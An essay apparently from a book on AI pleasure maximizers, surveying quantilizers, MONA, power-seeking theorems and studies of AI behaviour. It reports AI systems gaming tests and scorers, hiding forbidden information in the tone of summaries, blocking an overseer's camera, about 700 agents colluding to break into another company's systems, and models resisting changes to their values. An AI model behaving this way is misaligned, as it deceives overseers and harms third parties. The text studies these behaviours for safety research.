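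Lucas and Comstock's requirement that nobody become unhappy would rule out many terrible plans, but not a sudden and painless killing, since the dead are not unhappy. They add that an adequate choice is one that no informed, reasonable person could reject. That would rule out the killing, but the protection then comes from people's judgment rather than from satisficing. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* also describes a more practical safeguard, in which HedonMed would avoid any decision so inhumane that everyone would agree to switch it off. This works only if people can switch it off, and they might not be able to do that with a more powerful machine.

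The chapter ends by giving such machines "only the duty to produce the greatest good", which again requires them to maximize. If happiness is the only good, it is hard to explain why a machine should stop at enough happiness when it could easily produce more.

How a satisficer picks among adequate options matters more than the standard it sets. Kwa and colleagues modeled one that picks at random, in proportion to how likely each option would ordinarily be. With a modest standard, most qualifying options are ordinary and fairly good. But if the errors in its scoring are heavy-tailed and the standard keeps rising, the qualifying options are increasingly those with the largest errors, and their average true value falls back to what it would be without optimization.

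### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed replacing maximizers with "quantilizers", which use random choice to provide a safety guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with an agent that has to make money on the stock market. If the agent maximizes its profit, it may cause a crash, because its objective doesn't penalize one.

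A quantilizer starts from a list of actions people might ordinarily take in a situation and how often they take each one. It ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the top fraction, q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often people take it. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to things people sometimes do.

A quantilizer that keeps only a fraction q of ordinary behavior makes any action at most 1 ÷ q times as likely, so expected harm is at most 1 ÷ q times its ordinary level, however wrong the objective is. If q = 0.01 and an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most a hundred times as high, or one in ten thousand. By contrast, the system in the last row of the table of heavy-tailed errors made a disaster ten million times likelier while its KL divergence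 barely changed.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares weaker optimization to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. That apple is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked it. A maximizer with a flawed objective might search the heap and find the rotten one.

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 ranked the ways people ordinarily spend a free evening by how much pleasure they bring. It would choose things like weddings and long-awaited reunions, and would almost never choose to make hedonium, because people almost never try to. It would be less reliable at avoiding common harms. If one evening in 500 involves a dangerous drug that feels wonderful, the quantilizer might choose the drug one time in five. Weaker optimization doesn't correct this kind of fault in hedonism, just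 as it didn't stop JEREMY from recommending that one person be killed to save five.

The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many decisions. If each decision carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions is about 63 percent. The risk grows faster in plans with several steps. If a robot quantilizes each of three steps separately with q = 0.01, a particular sequence can become a million times (100 × 100 × 100) more likely than it is among people. Quantilizing whole plans would limit the factor to 100, but the designers would need to know how often people carry out each plan from beginning to end.

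Even for single actions, the guarantee is only as good as the list, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy list would come from. People's past behavior could supply one for driving or nursing, but there is no record of people running a city of a billion robots. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines quantilizing for any starting list. If the list gives equal weight to everything an agent could do, the limit of 1 ÷ q still holds, but it is of little use when many of those actions are dangerous. Training a quantilizer is another obstacle, which one reply in the comments on a newsletter from the research group Forethought calls an open problem.

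### Looking only one step ahead

Another way to weaken optimization is to shorten the future it takes into account. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes doing this in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an early step can be rewarded for making a later cheat possible. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

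The team tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their thoroughness. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then bad code that passed them. Under MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better code, judged by separate high-quality tests. This held across ten runs of each method. The setting was rather artificial because the researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

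In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that the same income and expenses left "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

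A separate model checked the summaries for mentions of nationality, but this monitoring probably didn't teach the first model to hide nationality. The first model probably avoided the subject from the start, and training made use of that habit. The team once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, which rewarded the first model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it.

The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The camera was supposed to end the game after the first box, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push both in, which nearly doubled its score. An agent guided by approval that looked only one move ahead pushed in a single box, as intended. As the researchers had the agent look further ahead, it became more likely to block the camera.

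Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control what happens after its current step. The proof doesn't cover cheating within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers, or misleading the overseer about how useful a step will be. It also doesn't cover goals that a model picked up before this training.

The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, an unchanging copy of a model finished the task, and approval depended on the result. The model being trained soon learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality influenced the decisions again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends the grid experiment, emphasizes this problem. The more approval depends on what the agent achieves, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement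 learning.

For a pleasure maximizer, a short horizon would remove the reason to spend years acquiring money and factories, but the agent could still give someone an overwhelming dose of a drug right now. The overseer's approval could prevent that, but approval reflects everything the overseer cares about, so the agent would no longer be pursuing pleasure alone. Because MONA changes both the objective and the strength of optimization, it is a promising safety measure but not a clean test of which one matters.

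### The price of holding back

Limiting optimization to prevent disasters also makes breakthroughs less likely. Marklund and colleagues proved that limiting an agent's capability can make it useful as well as safe, but they point out that superintelligence's great promise is to do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. If one ordinary research plan in a billion would lead to a cure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have at most a one in ten million chance of choosing such a plan. MONA has a similar drawback. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues think today's risks are too small to justify this loss, so they do not recommend MONA for current systems.

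Competition makes the loss harder to accept. In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA scored lower on the reward that its developers could measure and did better only on tests that real developers might not have. A company that compared the two models by the measured reward would choose the one that cheated. If nine companies limit their systems and a tenth doesn't, the tenth has an advantage, and the danger from its system is as great as before.

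Users can also accidentally undo a limit. Someone who runs a quantilizer with q = 0.01 a hundred times and keeps the highest-scoring result can make a harmful action up to 10,000 times likelier than it ordinarily is. Safety then depends on what people do with the output, as it does with a powerful adviser.

Designers also have to know the safe level of optimization in advance. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because their gold model gave the true reward for every answer. If developers could measure the true reward that easily, they would hardly need a proxy. The theorem on limited capability doesn't show how to find that level either. The quantilizing agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also needs someone to set its threshold, and the paper leaves open how an agent could adjust it through experience.

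If trouble grew gradually, as it does on the curve d(a − bd), developers could increase the strength of optimization a little at a time and stop when the results got worse. But *Embedded Agency* argues that different failures appear at successively higher levels of optimization, and that deliberate manipulation appears last. A system strong enough to manipulate its overseers would have reason to behave well until testing was over, so good results at one level are weak evidence that the next level is safe.

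## Do current AI systems pursue fixed goals with strong optimization?

Some of the most capable AI systems of 2026 have openly cheated on tests to get better scores. This is the closest that current systems come to the feared agent that maximizes a single number. But a test score isn't pleasure, and a system that cheats on a test may not have a fixed goal.

### Cheating for a score

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR could not settle on a number because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as trying to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.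 METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

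METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The interval in the middle row is very wide because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 23, and the whole difference comes from attempts that passed a test without doing the task as intended. The test score is a proxy for skill, and the model found ways to raise the score without becoming more skilled. If strong optimization is the cause, we should expect this behavior whatever the proxy stands for. If the score had been people's reported happiness, we should expect a similar model to look for ways to improve the reports without making people happier.

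But METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. If different wording makes a model cheat less, the score isn't the only thing guiding it. METR was also partly reassured that the misbehavior was open, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to hide it.

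In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to keep apart, worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how an automated scorer judged their work, not stealing the answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, which they could pass only by fooling the scorer.

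This looks like the pattern alignment researchers predicted. The agents treated access to another company's computers as a means to a better score, and their interest in it fell sharply once many of their runs had ended and they had learned little about the scorer from it. They kept up a shared project for days, though they sometimes came into conflict with each other.

However, the agents' motives don't fit the simple picture of score maximizers. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse to do this unless it had already lost its chance of passing, and the recruiting agents looked for ones with little left to lose. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their peers, even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside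 their task. The investigators inferred these motives mostly from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

A test also has a natural limit, since an agent that has passed gains nothing from passing more thoroughly, just as JEREMY's form caps an evening's score. Total pleasure has no such limit, so an agent maximizing it would always have a reason to go further. The incident therefore probably understates what agents this persistent would do for an unlimited objective. It provides no evidence about whether pleasure is a worse objective than any other unlimited quantity.

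### Consistent preferences

A system could cheat on every test and still have no lasting goal beyond the current one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have stable values by asking 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated each question with the two outcomes in reverse order.

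They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average utility of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

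These scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models had them in less than 1 percent of triples.

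The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their preferences changed, as one would expect of a system with fixed goals. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist having their values changed.

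None of the values reported in "Utility Engineering" was hedonism. The paper compared how models trade off different people's well-being, measured in years of healthy life, and found that GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. In another comparison, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Bentham, who counted everyone equally, would have rejected both preferences. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny favoring one country's people over another's.

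The models also valued quantities differently from a hedonistic utilitarian. For each good, the researchers fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, which often matched the models' choices very well. On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. If all the lives were equally pleasant, the second step would be worth ten times as much under a theory that adds up pleasure, because it adds 90 lives instead of 9. Such a steep decline in the value of each additional unit would make a model much less willing to sacrifice everything else for an enormous quantity of one good.

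So these models seem to have a fairly consistent ranking that reflects many values. A consistent ranking is necessary for the dangers of a pleasure maximizer but far from sufficient, since JEREMY's rankings were perfectly consistent. The forced-choice questions also measure only what a model says it prefers, not what it would work for over many hours. The agents in the July incident had presumably learned from text that condemns breaking into computers, and would probably have condemned it themselves if asked.

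### Failures that look like a mess

Perhaps AI systems fail mostly by being inconsistent and not by pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much each contributes. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. For example, a hypothetical model with a bias² of 9 and a variance of 1 has an error-incoherence of 10 percent. One with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9 has the same total error but an error-incoherence of 90 percent.

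The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. In all of these, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones but much less consistent with each other.

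On easy questions, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias (systematic error) shrank much faster than their variance (inconsistent error), so they learned the correct goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

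Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a bad goal. They point out that a language model has to be trained to act as an optimizer, and argue that this takes considerable effort. This is a reason to doubt that strong optimizers will appear by accident. It is less reassuring if developers make that effort, as they do whenever they reward a model for completing long tasks.

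Critics objected to the paper's measure of incoherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, imagines a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. Nearly all of its tiny error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, even though it does almost the same thing every time. By the same definition, a rock is perfectly coherent, as is a broken model that gives one answer to every question. The post also complains that the paper largely assumes away models that deliberately deceive. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments do not settle whether the paper's conclusion is correct.

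The first criticism is right about what the ratio can show. A high share of variance means that a model's remaining errors are scattered, but the model may still have a goal, just as someone can drive to work by a different route each day and still arrive at the same office.

The researchers point out a limit of their study that matters even more for a pleasure maximizer. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its designers intended. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the second gap was close to zero. They worry that if the training objective were badly specified, this gap would become the main source of error as models improved, because the other sources would shrink. An agent that perfectly maximized pleasure would make this kind of error if its designers also cared about friendship.

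Averaging can also reduce inconsistency. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the example with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9, averaging nine answers would reduce the variance to 1 and the error-incoherence from 90 to 50 percent. Averaging is rarely possible for actions in the world, since an agent can't usually undo a step and try again. But the researchers expect other ways of correcting errors to work similarly, and these may include hundreds of agents sharing results. Such sharing could explain how the agents in the July incident kept a common purpose for days even though individual agents crashed, quarreled or ran out of time. Those agents also included newer models than any in the *Hot Mess* experiments.

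### Whether strict maximizing is possible

Heylighen (2026) raises a more radical objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that no machine could strictly maximize anything in the real world because there are too many options to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Real events have no fixed list of moves. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, meteorites, tree roots and software bugs, every way of dealing with each of them, and how those remedies might interfere with one another.

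Heylighen thinks that language models avoid this problem by considering only plausible next steps, which they learn from human writing along with human values. In his example, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, even if it knew how to use it, because nothing in its training would make that suggestion plausible. He concludes that intelligence and values can't be separated in the way the paperclip story requires. If he is right, a language model told to maximize pleasure would interpret the request much as a decent person would.

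The counting argument is weaker than it seems, because a strong optimizer only has to find options that score far higher than the ones people would find. Picking the single best of 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers would take about 6,600 bits of selection, which is impossible by exhaustive search, but chess programs beat every human player while examining only a minute fraction of the possible games. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, answers a similar objection by observing that humans have come close to taking over the world. The difficulty of computing optimal supply lines does not show that Hitler could not have won. Similarly, an AI could use up the planet building a hedonium factory that is far from the best one possible.

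Heylighen argues that unethical continuations are so improbable that a model "will simply not make them". This is more persuasive for ordinary conversations than for agents under pressure. The agents in the July incident recognized that what they were doing was unethical and did it anyway. Heylighen grants that the more a developer forces a model to maximize one value, the more the model will look for loopholes. But he thinks such a model would also be less flexible and less intelligent, and so a poor candidate for conquering the world. He doesn't rule out a model that keeps most of the abilities it learned from human text and is also trained hard on a score.

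### Whether most goals lead to power

Omohundro predicted that an advanced AI would gather resources and resist being turned off. His prediction rests on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, which alignment researchers call instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave this idea a mathematical form.

In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much it cares about later rewards. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals:

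power = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (best total reward from this state − reward of the state itself)

The first factor keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Subtracting the state's own reward means power measures only influence over the future.

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so the formula gives it a power of 0.5, the average reward. If the agent could instead move to either of two states and stay there, it would choose the one with the higher reward, which averages about 0.67. With nine states to choose from, the average is 0.9.

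A second theorem concerns which action the agent takes. Suppose it must either shut down or enter a room with two places to stay, and someone assigns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. A patient agent goes where the reward is highest, so it shuts down under two of the six possible arrangements and enters the room under the other four. With nine places in the room, it would enter under 90 percent of the arrangements. In general, if the futures opened up by one action contain a relabeled copy of those opened up by another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favor the first action as favor the second. The theorem requires that the agent can't reach either set of futures by some other action.

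The original results also assume that the agent sees its whole situation and follows an optimal policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes much the same assumptions about its agent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* acknowledges that real agents see only part of the world and may be far from optimal after training. It extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a system's settings can redirect it toward different outcomes. According to Turner, this later work also shows that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

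The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these theorems can't support the fear of human extinction. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. A stronger one is that many agents would pursue power. The fear of catastrophe requires a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

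One of his three objections to the theorems is that they concern whether an agent avoids shutdown, which it can do without taking over the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will also gather resources at everyone else's expense.

Another objection uses an imaginary environment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, and the agent can never leave this network. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland under about 98 percent of reward arrangements, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. If so, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If instead a clever agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, then the number of states in a region is a poor guide to what agents will choose, and the argument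 about shutdown fails too.

Thorstad's last objection is that counting arrangements of rewards doesn't predict what a particular agent will do. An agent that assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown and less to everything else will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of its rewards would make it do something else. The count matters only if training could easily have produced one of those rearrangements, and he finds it hard to tell whether it could have.

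Other philosophers partly accept instrumental convergence. Thorstad reports that Dmitri Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might close some off, for example by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that instrumental convergence has some truth but may predict little, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, a laboratory gives more power than a seat in parliament to an agent that wants to cure a disease, but less to one that wants to change the law. Tarsney thinks the idea becomes more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

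These objections are much weaker when applied to a pleasure maximizer, because we know its goal. It could produce more pleasure with a galaxy than with a house, and we can see this without counting arrangements of rewards. It would choose Dreamland only if counting sheep there produced more pleasure than it could make outside. Once it could make hedonium, it would gain little from keeping people around to interact with. Thorstad would not rob a bank because he has other values, which a strict pleasure maximizer lacks by definition. He describes a dangerous goal as one whose achievable gains could outweigh the loss of humanity, and making hedonium closely fits that description.

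So the dispute is about whether anyone will build such an agent. Thorstad doubts it, partly because language models understand morality well. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumors to speed up the research. It refused, saying its goal was to save lives without creating needless harm. Mazeika and colleagues found something similar when they rated outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models moderately favored outcomes that gave an AI more non-coercive power, and this tendency did not grow with model size. Larger models generally disfavored coercive power, though a few capable ones did not.

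Both results come from asking models questions, and neither model had anything to gain from answering differently. In July 2026, agents that could gain a higher score by breaking into a company's computers recognized the moral objection and did it anyway. This weakens the inference from a model's moral understanding to its behavior, but it doesn't refute Thorstad, since breaking into a company's computers is far less extreme than disempowering humanity.

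### Testing a hedonic objective

The models in METR's research, the July incident, and the studies of preferences and inconsistency were all pursuing test scores or answering questions. None of these cases involved a capable agent with the objective of maximizing pleasure. The closest experiments, small ones with Gemma and Qwen3, rewarded points in a game and utilitarian answers to written dilemmas rather than pleasure.

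A better test would put a strong agent in a simulated town and reward it for the residents' total pleasure. But pleasure in a simulation is a number that programmers define, so the agent would again be raising a score. If it tampered with the number, that would confirm that agents exploit proxies, as the cheating on METR's tasks already suggests. A hedonist could object that no resident was any happier. To test hedonism, the designers would have to make tampering impossible and then see what the agent did to the town when it could raise the number only as intended.

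The result would depend on how the researchers gave the agent its objective. A language model told to maximize pleasure would probably treat the instruction as GPT-4o treated the order to cure cancer, as one consideration among many. Its good behavior would come from values it had learned elsewhere. Training the model for a long time to maximize the residents' total pleasure might gradually remove those values, and comparing the two versions would show how much of the safety came from them. Even so, if the model turned down an offer of hedonium in the simulated town, the researchers would have to consider whether it had recognized the scenario from the many warnings about hedonium in its training data.
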